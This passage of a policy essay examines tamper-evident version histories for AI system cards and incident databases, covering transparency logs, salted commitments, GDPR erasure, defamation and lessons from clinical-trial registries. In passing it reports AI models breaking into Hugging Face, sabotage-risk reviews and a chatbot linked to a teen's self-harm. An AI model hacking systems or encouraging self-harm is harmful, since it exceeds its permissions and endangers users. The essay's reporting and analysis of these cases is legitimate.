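| Registration policy | The log operator's rules for accepting an entry |
| Receipt | The operator's signed proof that the entry is in the log |

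Under the registration policy, an operator could refuse any new version of a system card that lacked a version number, a date or a reason for the change, which an ordinary time-stamping service doesn't do. The operator would have to put the policy in the log too, so readers could see if it later relaxed the rules. It can check that a company has given a reason, but not that the reason is true.

SCITT also lets different issuers make conflicting statements about the same subject. If a company registered a card with a score of 21 percent, an outside laboratory could register its own result of 35 percent under the same name, and readers could find both. A company with a confidential report could register only the report's hash. It could also register the same statement with several services in case one log failed.

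Birkholz and colleagues want publishers to be unable to "hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later". The SCITT standard partly meets this goal. It requires a service to keep one append-only history and show it to everyone, but lets operators choose how, whether through special hardware, agreement among several computers or cryptographic evidence. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. A receipt alone therefore does not rule out a split view, so a publisher choosing a SCITT service should ask whether independent witnesses check it. The standard also does not specify how interested parties learn of a new version, so someone still has to build the alerts.

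### What a history would cost

Storage costs little. For a database of 10,000 incident records with ten versions each, the 100,000 hashes take up 3.2 megabytes at 32 bytes per hash. An inclusion proof needs about 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. If the text and tags of each version average 5 kilobytes, keeping every version in full takes another 500 megabytes.

Traffic costs more than storage, as the people who run the AI Incident Database have discovered. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the database's servers sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 full downloads. In December the traffic exceeded its hosting arrangement's free allowance, and costs spiked. Cryptography would add little to these costs. If 80,000 downloads had each included 3.2 megabytes of hashes, the extra traffic would have been 256 gigabytes, or about $23 for the month at a typical cloud price of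 nine cents a gigabyte.

A large organisation can also afford to run a log. Let's Encrypt's first tile-based log cost $10,000 a year and held far more entries than any incident database would have. A small log could be hosted on a web server that the publisher already pays for.

Staff time is the main expense. In the example above, each record has nine revisions after the first version, or 90,000 in all. At five minutes per note, explaining every revision would take 7,500 hours, roughly four years of full-time work for one person. If editors explain only substantive changes, and these make up a fifth of the total, the work falls to 1,500 hours. That share is close to the one in the study of US news sites, where 22 percent of changes altered a paragraph's meaning. At $50 an hour, the notes would cost $75,000, or $7,500 a year if the revisions are spread over a decade. The figures for time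 and pay are guesses, but hashes would be a tiny part of the total cost under any plausible figures.

Other staff costs are harder to estimate. Someone has to write the export rules, replace signing keys when employees leave, recruit witnesses and investigate failed checks. The work is irregular, but the publisher needs a person who can do it at short notice.

The AI Incident Database would find even modest costs difficult. It reached more than 400,000 active users in 2025, but McGregor describes a tight budget and doubts that charitable grants suit long-term maintenance. The organisation is seeking sponsors among companies that sell AI safety and compliance services, and offers them "direct input into the development of the database". McGregor gives no total budget, so outsiders can't work out what share a log would take. The sponsors' influence over the database would give readers another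 reason to want a history that can be checked independently.

A small database can use an outside log or time-stamping service instead of running its own log. The AI Incident Database, for example, already publishes downloadable snapshots and could submit the hash of each one. A year of weekly snapshots would produce 52 hashes, or less than 2 kilobytes. Anyone who had downloaded a snapshot could then prove that it was the original, even if the database later replaced its own copy.

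## Removing private, defamatory or dangerous material from a permanent record

Correcting a document isn't enough when the old version is harmful. An incident record may name a private victim or repeat a false accusation, and a system card may give a detail that helps someone carry out an attack. An append-only history would keep that text readable after the publisher corrected the current version. Publishers therefore need a way to remove harmful text that doesn't also let them rewrite the rest of the history.

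### A private victim's name

Suppose scammers take €9,000 from Anna Peeters, an 81-year-old in Ghent, by cloning her grandson's voice. A local newspaper names her, and an editor copies her name into an incident record. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules for the AI Incident Database, the editor should have written "elderly scam victims" instead, because her name adds nothing. Atherton and McGregor favour naming people who are central to an event or have chosen a public role, such as plaintiffs and whistleblowers. But they also tell editors to preserve the wording of news reports copied into the database, so her name could remain in an attached article after the editor removed it from the record.

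Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask an organisation to erase personal data about them, for example when it no longer needs the data. It makes exceptions for freedom of expression, legal duties, legal claims, and archiving or research in the public interest. The archiving and research exception applies only if erasure would probably defeat or seriously impair the purpose of the archive or research. Removing Peeters's name is unlikely to do so, since researchers mainly need to know how the scam worked and what it cost. A minister who had approved a faulty benefits algorithm would have a weaker claim to erasure, because readers have an interest in knowing who was responsible.

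The AI Incident Database is American, and whether the GDPR binds it depends on facts such as whether it offers its service to people in the EU. Its *Privacy Policy* lists rights to correction and deletion for people the GDPR covers, but the policy deals mainly with the site's own users and has no specific procedure for someone named in an incident.

Newspapers get similar requests about their archives. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Belgian order requiring Le Soir to anonymise the online version of a 1994 article about a fatal car crash. The driver had since obtained legal rehabilitation, but anyone who searched for his name could find the story. The original remained available in print. Removing the name and keeping the account would also work for most incident records.

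### A false accusation

If a record says that a named hospital technician switched off an AI alarm, and an inquiry finds that the technician wasn't on duty, the word "allegedly" may not protect the database from a defamation claim. Courts in many countries treat someone who repeats an accusation much like the person who first made it, although they protect fair reports of court proceedings and some journalism in the public interest. US federal law largely shields websites from liability for text that other people supply, but not for sentences that a site's own editors write.

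How long someone can sue over an old version also depends on whether each viewing counts as a new publication. Under earlier English law, it did. In 1849 a court let the Duke of Brunswick sue over a 17-year-old newspaper article because his servant had just bought a copy. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the one-year limit for suing now runs from the first publication. Most US states also count from first publication, though their time limits vary.

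The English rule covers only republication by the same publisher, so a watchdog that posts its own saved copy starts a new limitation period. The rule also doesn't apply if the statement is republished in a materially different manner, and a court can consider how prominent the statement has become. Moving an old accusation from a little-used archive to a front-page comparison of versions could therefore lead to a new claim.

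European judges have often preferred notices to deletion. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that The Times should have attached a notice to archived articles that were the subject of a libel case. In 2013 it ruled against two Polish lawyers who wanted a newspaper to delete an article from its website, even though they had already won a libel case over it. The court thought judges should not rewrite history by removing every trace of a defamatory publication, and suggested that a note about the judgment would have been enough.

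The editors should withdraw the accusation against the technician and put a notice on every old version that contains it. If a court orders removal, or the accusation keeps harming the technician despite the notice, the editors can remove the name. A falsely accused company can also sue for defamation, but it has no right to erasure under the GDPR, which protects only people.

### A hazardous detail

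A system card might describe a successful attack on a model's safeguards in enough detail for readers to repeat it. People have no general legal right to make the company delete the description, although California lets developers redact their disclosures for public safety. The stronger argument for removing it is prudence. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues warn in a guide to AI incident reporting that sharing active security or misuse threats before anyone has fixed them is dangerous.

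A company that removes a passage because it reveals an unfixed flaw can restore the passage after fixing the flaw. But a laboratory step that would help someone make a pathogen stays dangerous, so it may never be safe to publish.

### How EU regulators treat hashes

Keeping only hashes in the log makes the text easier to delete, but a hash may also count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this in guidelines on blockchains, shared ledgers whose entries are very hard to alter. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the board published a draft in April 2025 and a final version with very few changes on 7 July 2026.

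The EDPB (2026) regards a hash of personal data as personal data, even if the publisher added a salt (a long random value) to the data before hashing. It generally considers an unsalted hash inadequate protection on a public blockchain. If the publisher deletes a strong salt that has never leaked, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data.

The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) reasoning about append-only storage in blockchains also applies to a transparency log with one operator. The EDPB says that technical impossibility doesn't excuse a breach of the GDPR, and that designers who made no provision for deletion may have to delete the entire chain. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that the draft guidelines overlooked the immutable nature of blockchains, but the EDPB kept the warning.

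Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, asked the EDPB to confirm that destroying a decryption key, or the data stored outside the chain, would satisfy the right to erasure. The EDPB answered that erasing the outside data may prevent identification, depending on the method and the facts.

The guidelines also seem to conflict on salted hashes. In one passage, the EDPB says that if an organisation must put personal data on a blockchain, it should use a form that only proves the data existed, such as a keyed hash. Later, it advises against recording personal data in hashed form because erasure requests would be difficult to grant. A cautious publisher would keep names out of logged records and salt the hashes anyway, in case a name got through.

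Whether a hash is personal data can also depend on who holds it. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled on comments that a public body had passed to the consultancy Deloitte without the writers' names. According to eucrim, the court found that such data may still be personal for the organisation that collected it, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can also be personal for one party and anonymous for another under the EDPB's newer draft. On this reasoning, a witness that stores only a log's latest root probably holds no personal data, while the database that holds the text and salt does.

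The EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes satisfy the right to rectification, even though the first entry remains visible. This fits the technician's case better than Peeters's, because a correction would clear the technician but only repeat Peeters's name.

### Email addresses in Sigstore and files in Bitcoin

Permanent logs already contain material that people might want removed. When someone logs in to the signing service Sigstore with an email account, the service puts the address in a certificate and records it in a public log. Its signing tool warns users that nobody can remove the address later. An employee who signed a system card with a personal account would leave that address in the log permanently. A company can avoid this by signing from an automated system or a shared account.

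Anyone who pays a transaction fee can add data to Bitcoin's blockchain. In 2018 a team led by Roman Matzutt at RWTH Aachen University reported finding about 1,600 files in it. Two of them listed a total of 274 links to child abuse material. Forum users claimed that a third file, an image, showed abuse, but the researchers could not verify this. Everyone who keeps a full copy of the blockchain also stores these files. Matzutt's team warned that this could make possessing the blockchain illegal in some countries, though no court had yet ruled on it.

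A log that accepts only fixed-length hashes leaves much less room for private, defamatory or dangerous material. Its operator should still restrict free-text fields, such as titles and reasons for a change, because someone could enter a home address or an accusation there.

### Guessing a name from its hash

An attacker can't run a hash function backwards, but can hash likely inputs and compare the results with the stored hash. Suppose the database deletes "Anna Peeters" and leaves an unsalted hash of the name in its log. Ten thousand first names and 100,000 surnames make a billion combinations. At ten million hashes a second, the attacker can try them all in 100 seconds.

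Hashing the whole record doesn't help if most of it is still public:

`Scammers took €9,000 from [removed], aged 81, by cloning her grandson's voice.`

The attacker puts each candidate name into the gap, hashes the complete sentence and compares the result with the logged hash, which only the right name will match. The tree of system card versions described earlier has this weakness because its leaves are plain hashes of the text. Time-stamped database snapshots have it too, although hashing a large file for each guess would slow the attacker down.

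Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, sets out a salted alternative. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF, and has no official standing. Its formula for each field of a record is:

`commitment = H( field name || 0x00 || salt || 0x00 || text )`

The result is called a commitment because the publisher can't later produce a different text that matches it. Including the field name prevents someone from passing off one field's commitment as another's. Each field gets its own random salt of at least 128 bits, so there are at least 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. An attacker who had guessed "Anna Peeters" and could try ten billion salts a second would still need around 10^21 years to confirm the guess.

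Once the publisher destroys a random salt of this length, an attacker without a copy can't test guesses at the value, even if it is short or predictable. Reilly says this in one section but warns in another that people could still guess such a value. The danger is that someone may have kept a copy of the salt.

### Deleting the text and leaving a tombstone

For a public incident record, the process would work like this:

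1. Before publishing a version, the database generates a new salt and computes the commitment.
2. It enters only the commitment in the log, and puts the text and salt on its ordinary website. Readers can download both and check them against the log.
3. If the right person approves a removal, the database deletes the text and salt from the website and its backups.
4. It adds a tombstone to the log as a new entry.

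The tombstone for the Peeters record might be:

```
{"incident": 57, "version": 3, "field": "description",
 "action": "removed", "date": "2026-11-04",
 "ground": "privacy of a harmed person",
 "approved_by": "privacy editor", "sealed_copy": false}
```

The commitment stays in its original place, so the log's old roots and proofs still work. A reader can see that version 3 existed and why the database removed part of it, but can't recover the scam victim's name from the log. The database can then add version 4, which describes her only as an elderly victim of a scam.

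If the material is defamatory or dangerous, the publisher should seal the text and salt rather than destroy them. Sealing means taking them off the website and giving a copy to someone who keeps it confidential. A technician who wants to sue needs evidence of the accusation, and an investigator may need to read the hazardous passage.

| Case | What to remove | Text and salt | When to review the decision |
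|---|---|---|---|
| Private victim | The name, in every version and attached report | Delete | Only if someone disputes the removal |
| False accusation | Often nothing beyond the current claim; the name if a notice isn't enough | Seal | When any lawsuit ends |
| Hazardous detail | The dangerous passage | Seal with an outside reviewer or regulator | When the company fixes the flaw, if it can |

A tombstone can itself cause harm. Reilly's version, called an Erasure Record, lists the affected entry and fields, the time of the erasure and the basis for it, but must not identify who requested it. Reilly recommends grouping the related notices that log people's requests if they are so rare that the timing alone could identify someone. Attackers can also use a tombstone for a hazardous passage to learn which old copy to look for. The publisher could delay the tombstone briefly while archives remove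 their copies, as long as an outside reviewer knows about the removal and holds the publisher to a deadline.

### Withholding one passage of a system card

If a company hashes a system card as one file, removing a paragraph leaves readers unable to check any of the rest. It can avoid this by making a separate commitment for each section before publication. Suppose a card has four sections, with commitments c1 to c4:

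```
c1 = summary            c2 = test results
c3 = attack details     c4 = safeguards

version root = H( H(c1 || c2) || H(c3 || c4) )
```

The company enters the version root in the log. A month later it discovers that section 3 would help attackers, so it withdraws that section's text and salt but leaves c3, the section's salted hash, on the page. A reader can hash sections 1, 2 and 4 with their salts, combine the results with c3, and get the same version root. If the company had also raised a test score in section 2, the root would not match.

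Suppose the company gives the sealed section and its salt to an auditor, who hashes them and gets c3. The auditor then knows that the section is the original text and that the public card differs from the original card only in section 3. This would be useful in California, where developers must keep the unredacted version for five years. The regulator could check that the company had not softened a passage in the meantime.

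The company has to divide the document before logging it, because it can't split an existing hash later. Smaller parts let it withhold less. A card with 200 paragraphs would need 200 salts and 200 commitments, which take up only 9,600 bytes in total. The official text would need a structured format instead of a single PDF, with fixed rules for where each paragraph begins and ends.

Each version also needs new salts. If the dangerous paragraph appears unchanged in versions 3 to 7, the company must withdraw it from all five. If it had used the same salt throughout, anyone who found one copy it forgot to delete could test guesses against every version.

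### Copies that people already have

Deleting a record and its salt works less well for public documents than for confidential ones. Readers need the salt to check a public record, so anyone who downloaded the record probably has the salt too. That person can still republish Peeters's name after the deletion and prove that the record is genuine.

In Reilly's system, an organisation keeps its salts confidential and discloses individual fields to named recipients. Each disclosure identifies its recipient, so a leak can be traced. Reilly acknowledges that recipients keep what they received and that only contracts can control those copies. An incident database has no contract with most of its users.

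Under the GDPR, an organisation that must erase personal data it has made public must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing the data. A public list of withdrawn incidents, like the one proposed earlier for trackers, could help. An entry could identify version 3 of incident 57 by number, without repeating the name, so that a tracker's software could delete it. The database could also ask the Internet Archive to take down its copy, but it could not reach everyone who had saved the page.

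The surest protection is therefore to leave the name out of the first version. Reilly requires this for incident entries, which may describe the kind and scale of harm but must not identify the people affected, even through a salted commitment. This is harder for a database that copies news articles. It could replace private victims' names in the copied text and mark each replacement, but that would conflict with Atherton and McGregor's rule on preserving a source's wording. An exception for private victims seems worth making, since anyone who needs the original can usually follow the link to the newspaper.

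### Who decides on a removal

Wikipedia keeps nearly every version of its articles public, but it has two ways to hide material in the rest. One is revision deletion, in which an administrator hides a version's text, its author's name or the summary of the edit. The version stays listed in the page history, and a public log shows which administrator hid the material and why. Other administrators can still read the hidden material and restore it. Administrators may use revision deletion for serious copyright violations or grossly insulting text, but not for ordinary rudeness.

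Suppression is for more serious cases, such as private personal information and some libel. It hides material from administrators too, so only a small group of editors who have signed a confidentiality agreement can see it. The log of their actions is also private. On the English Wikipedia, an elected committee appoints these editors and handles complaints about them. If someone adds a phone number to an article and nobody notices for six edits, these editors have to suppress every version that contains it.

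An incident database could use the first method for most false accusations and the second for victims' names. Suppression protects people better, but the public has to trust those who use it. Publishing the number of suppressions each year for each reason would at least let readers see whether they were becoming more common.

Unlike Wikipedia's administrators, who usually have no personal stake in the text they hide, an AI company has a stake in its own system card. If it removes a paragraph, it needs someone outside the company to read the original. METR, the evaluation group, has done something similar for Anthropic's risk reports since a pilot in 2025, when it saw both redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on the redactions (METR, 2025).

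In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, and METR discussed the redactions in its public review. METR published separate reviews of two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained how the reviews differed. It also promised an updated review if later changes to the public report materially affected its opinions.

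For another review, of Anthropic's assessment of the risks of automating AI research, METR read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR tries to indicate where its conclusions rely on nonpublic evidence. Anthropic makes the redactions and METR comments on them, so readers have to trust METR's account of what is missing. If Anthropic had logged a cryptographic commitment for each paragraph, readers could also confirm that the rest of the report was unchanged.

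Anthropic also had its model Claude review one of its assessments, and published the result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident, one of the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A company's own model is not an independent judge, but the suggestion is good. A company can often leave out the working attack and still say which safeguard failed, for how long and with what result.

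An outside reader's independence also depends on the terms of access. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, four AI companies received private reports and then had a say over which nonpublic evidence METR could use, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In another case, Sato of METR publicly listed the kinds of material missing from a report that OpenAI had reviewed, such as longer extracts from a model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". Sato said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers learn much more from such a list than from a black bar, and a tombstone could include one.

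A company that wants to hide an embarrassing passage will probably call it hazardous, and nobody can check that claim from the log alone. The outside reader should therefore receive the sealed text and its salt when the passage is removed, and publish a short opinion on whether the danger is real and whether a summary would have been enough. If the reader disagrees with the company, the tombstone should record the disagreement.

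Incident databases should similarly separate fundraising from decisions about removal. The AI Incident Database hopes to attract corporate sponsors, and one of them might ask it to remove an accusation. Someone with no part in raising money should decide on that request, and the tombstone should disclose that a sponsor made it.

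## How permanent histories affect candour, and how they can be abused

Medical researchers have worked with public version histories for years. Before a clinical trial starts, they enter its plan in a public registry and name the primary outcome, the main result they intend to measure. They can update the entry later, but registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov keep the earlier versions. This makes it possible to check whether people report more honestly when anyone can look up what they originally planned.

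### Switched outcomes in clinical trials

Researchers who choose their outcome after seeing the data can easily make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If the team presents that outcome as its original target, readers have no reason to doubt it unless they check the trial registry, which shows that the plan was different.

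Under CONSORT, a reporting standard that many medical journals endorse, researchers may change an outcome if they disclose the change in the paper and explain it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) tested whether five leading journals enforced this rule. It compared each of the 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the plan its researchers had recorded before the trial began.

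The researchers correctly reported 76 percent of the 97 primary outcomes they had planned and 55 percent of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. Goldacre and colleagues found problems in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
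|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 (as online comments) |
| JAMA | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The Lancet took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The New England Journal of Medicine replied that any interested reader could compare the documents. But each comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours, and even the journal's editors got one wrong. They defended a hepatitis paper by pointing to results from the fourth week of treatment, but the plan had specified the fourth week after treatment ended.

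Editors at Annals objected that plans can be poor and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They have a point, since the letters didn't cover whether switching from the plan affected the trial's conclusions. But CONSORT already lets researchers abandon a bad plan if they tell readers.

Goldacre and colleagues mostly compared papers with a single early plan. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) used the full registry histories of 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. It also compared a random sample of 292 trials with their published papers. In 161 of these, the primary outcome had changed after the trial started, and only two of the 161 papers mentioned the change. In 67 trials the change was major, such as adding or dropping an outcome.

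In 41 of the 292 trials, the latest registry entry matched the paper, and only the older versions showed a change. Thirteen of these trials had major changes. Among all 1,746 trials, researchers changed the registered primary outcome of 131 after publishing their results.

*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that 130 of 389 trials changed a primary outcome between registration and publication. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found better disclosure in a small sample of early COVID-19 research. Researchers had changed the primary outcome in 19 of 87 registry entries and justified the change in eight of those 19.

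None of these studies can show how much switching there would be without public histories. Holst and colleagues found that trials registered more recently were less likely to have changes within the registry, and suggest that recent discussion of reporting practices may explain this. But every trial in their sample had finished by 2017, so the later ones also had less time to change.

The registries have made switching easier to detect, but it remains common. Few peer reviewers check the registry, and journals that receive evidence of a switch often do nothing. A history of AI safety documents would probably have the same weakness. A watchdog can compare versions of a safety framework, but it can't make the company explain a change. Getting an explanation would require a regulator or a large customer to treat an unexplained change as a reason to delay a release or a contract.

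### Lawsuits over old promises

A public history could also make companies disclose less. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped in 2018 that companies would report their own incidents to it, but eight years later few do. McGregor blames the fear of lawsuits, since US courts can order a company to hand over its internal accounts of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar suits were waiting. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability.

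This is an informed explanation, but McGregor offers no measurements to support it. Companies might also keep quiet to protect their reputations or avoid extra work. The argument also mainly concerns writing new accounts of harm. Old versions of a safety framework have already been public, and a court could order the company to produce them even if it had taken them off its website. A permanent history mostly makes them easier to find for people who haven't sued yet.

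One lawsuit shows how useful old versions can be to plaintiffs. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents first accused OpenAI of releasing a model without adequate testing. In October 2025 they amended their complaint after comparing successive versions of OpenAI's guidelines for the chatbot. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the parents' case, the comparison changed their legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The summary links to three versions on OpenAI's own websites:

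| Date of guidelines | Wording the parents cite |
|---|---|
| 2022 | "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" |
| May 2024 | "not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | "take care in risky situations" |

This is one side's account, and the full texts may also help OpenAI. TIME reports that OpenAI also wrote in the May 2024 guidelines that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Because the guidelines can describe behaviour that OpenAI's models don't yet show, their wording on a given date doesn't prove how ChatGPT was trained.

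On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and its own admissions about its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person, according to Stan (2026) in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that OpenAI said it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so.

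Companies therefore have good reason to fear their old promises, but it is less clear that this fear makes them publish less. OpenAI was still publishing its guidelines in 2026, after the Raine family used them against it, and a spokesperson responded to the states' suits by saying the company would keep sharing details of cases in which its AI misbehaved. But one company's stated intentions are weak evidence, and outsiders can't see what its lawyers have removed from a draft.

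### What a dated record is worth to an honest publisher

The same history can protect a company against a false accusation. Suppose a system card published on 3 March warns that a model gives unreliable advice about drug doses. In June a patient follows such advice and is hurt, and the patient's lawyer alleges that the company added the warning afterwards. The date on the company's website would be weak evidence, because the company controls the website. If the company had entered the card in a log with outside witnesses in March, it could prove that the warning was already there.

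A log can also help a company rebut a forged screenshot of a promise it never made. The company can show that no logged version contains the promise. A critic could reply that the company never logged the version in the screenshot, but that is harder to argue if the company logs every version automatically and outside archives have saved the same ones.

This benefit is still mostly hypothetical for AI companies, but plaintiffs are already using old documents. A company's lawyers may reasonably give more weight to the legal risk.

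### Confidential reports from pilots

Aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA runs, protects people who report mistakes in two ways. US aviation rules bar the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using the reports to take action against anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name. Pilots who break a rule can also avoid a penalty by reporting it, but according to NASA, only if the violation was inadvertent, they report it within 10 days, and they haven't been found guilty of another violation in the previous five years.

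Pilots thus have a selfish reason to report as well as a public-spirited one. By 2012 the system was collecting more than 60,000 reports a year, according to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association. The programme's director said the reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential crew activities during critical stages of flight.

That number doesn't show which protection matters most. It is also little evidence about the effects of permanence, because NASA can keep an anonymised report indefinitely without exposing the person who wrote it. The public database is also far from complete, since FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share of reports that enter it at less than 20 percent.

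AI companies would be harder to disguise than pilots, because thousands of pilots could have misheard the same instruction from a control tower, while only a few companies build the most advanced models. Removing OpenAI's name from a report about a model that broke into Hugging Face would not have hidden the company's identity for long. A confidential reporting system for AI would therefore have to withhold some reports entirely, or protect companies from penalties even when they can be identified.

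### Disputed reports on SaferProducts.gov

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) takes the opposite approach and names the manufacturer. It launched SaferProducts.gov in March 2011 to publish reports of harm from consumers, local government agencies and others. The law generally gives the manufacturer ten business days between receiving a report and its publication. In that time the manufacturer can submit a comment for publication or object that the report is materially inaccurate. If the CPSC agrees, it can reject the report, correct it or add information, even after publication.

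In 2011 a manufacturer sued as Company Doe to keep one report off the site. A local government agency had submitted the report, and the CPSC had decided to publish it over the company's objections. The judge ruled for the company in July 2012, finding that the report failed to link the company's product to the harm. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Holds that CPSC's Decision to Publish Report of Harm* (2012) quotes the judge calling the decision to publish a "gross abuse of discretion".

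The judge also let the company keep its name secret and sealed much of the case. Three consumer groups appealed, and in April 2014 a higher court ruled that harm to a company's reputation was not enough to justify sealing court records. Company Doe then identified itself as Ergobaby, which makes baby carriers (Consumer Federation of America, 2014). The lawsuit had kept the report out of the database, but it probably drew far more attention to the dispute than one entry among thousands would have.

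Such litigation seems to be rare. McGuireWoods' *Fourth Circuit Sets Precedent CPSIA Database Disclosure* (2014) called the case the first reported one of its kind, and people had already filed more than 11,500 complaints by December 2012, according to Consumer Federation of America (2012). Public naming didn't stop people from reporting, but most of them were reporting someone else's product, so the complaints are weak evidence of whether companies would report their own failures.

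The case also shows the risk of making a record permanent too early. If the CPSC had put the full report in an append-only log on the day it arrived, the judge's ruling would have come too late to keep it out. An incident database should finish its first review before it logs an accusation, or at first log only a salted hash that reveals nothing about the company.

### Hiding a change in plain sight

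A company can follow every rule of an append-only history and still mislead its readers. Suppose it publishes 40 versions of its safety framework in a month. In 39 of them it fixes links and commas, and in the other it changes "will pause" to "may pause". Every version is public, but few people will read them all, especially after weeks of automated alerts about trivial edits.

To keep substantive changes from being hidden among minor ones, the publisher should label each version as minor or substantive and never mix the two kinds of edit in one version. Outsiders can then check the versions labelled minor. If one of 40 is mislabelled, someone who reads ten at random has a one in four chance of finding it. It would be better to have software flag every changed number, deleted sentence and replacement of the word "will" for a person to read.

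People can apply such labels fairly consistently. When reviewers in the German study compared versions of the same registry entry, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was only 0.46 when they compared an entry with a paper, partly because entries and papers described outcomes differently. AI companies would make changes easier to judge by keeping the same structure and wording from one version to the next.

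### Writing so that nothing needs correcting

If a system card says that a model "performed acceptably" on hacking tests, the company may never have to correct it. A score of 12 percent is more useful but could turn out to be wrong. A strict rule on corrections could therefore encourage companies to be vague, as many journal retraction notices already are.

Trial registries have this problem too. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* compared 559 publications with the registry and found 74 trials whose entries did not clearly describe the primary outcome, so nobody could tell whether the researchers had changed it. Researchers had registered another 92 trials only after the trials ended.

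Disclosures should have required fields for each test's name, number of attempts, score and date, and for the result that would have triggered extra safeguards. A company that withholds any of these should have to write "withheld" and give a reason, so that readers can count the gaps. Removing detail should also count as a change. Holst and colleagues count a change from "seizure rate as recorded by family members" to "seizure rate", although they class it as minor. A similar loss of detail in a safety promise could be substantive. A company could still fill in every field for an easy test and leave out a harder one, so someone independent has to choose some of the tests.

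### Making the claim somewhere else

Companies also make safety claims in launch posts, advertisements and interviews. A company that logs only its system card can put its most flattering figure in a launch post and edit the post freely. The test scores that OpenAI changed after releasing GPT-6 Astra were in a launch post.

Medical researchers can also put conflicting claims in different places. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. The researchers might have been able to point to a matching document whichever outcomes they eventually reported.

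AI companies should therefore link every safety figure in a post to the logged version it came from, and readers should treat a figure without a link as advertising. Outsiders also need to archive the posts. Informal claims can still have legal consequences. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, cites the company's LinkedIn posts as evidence that it marketed ChatGPT as safe for teenagers.

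### False and coordinated incident reports

A permanent incident database is an attractive target for people who want to damage a company. Suppose that over one weekend, 30 accounts report that the same chatbot told them to mix two dangerous cleaning products, and each attaches a fake screenshot. If the database logs submissions automatically, it will preserve 30 false accusations and may add 30 incidents to its statistics.

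Editors should keep new submissions out of the public log until they have checked the evidence, for example by asking for a link to the original conversation. They should also group reports that seem to share a source, so that 30 copies of one story count as one incident at most. The company should get a short, fixed period to object, as manufacturers do on SaferProducts.gov.

Companies could abuse the right to object by objecting to everything, so the deadline should apply even if the dispute is unresolved. Editors could then publish a well-supported report with a "disputed" label and the company's reply, and withdraw it with a notice if it turned out to be false. They could also publish how many objections each company makes and how many succeed. Companies may also try to misuse removal procedures, so someone outside the company should read whatever it withdraws.

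### Honest corrections presented as cover-ups

Goldacre and colleagues published their working data during the project, and feedback revealed two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they had identified. They acknowledged both. A hostile writer could accurately report that the team changed its findings after criticism and leave out that the error rate was 0.26 percent.

A change with no stated reason is even easier to present as suspicious. The Florida complaint quotes OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's memory feature makes it "more helpful as you chat", and adds in a footnote that the company has since changed the wording to say that the feature makes responses more relevant and personalised. The footnote gives no date or reason for the edit and draws no conclusion from it. Some readers may suspect that OpenAI was retreating from the claim, though the company may just have been tidying the wording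 on its settings page.

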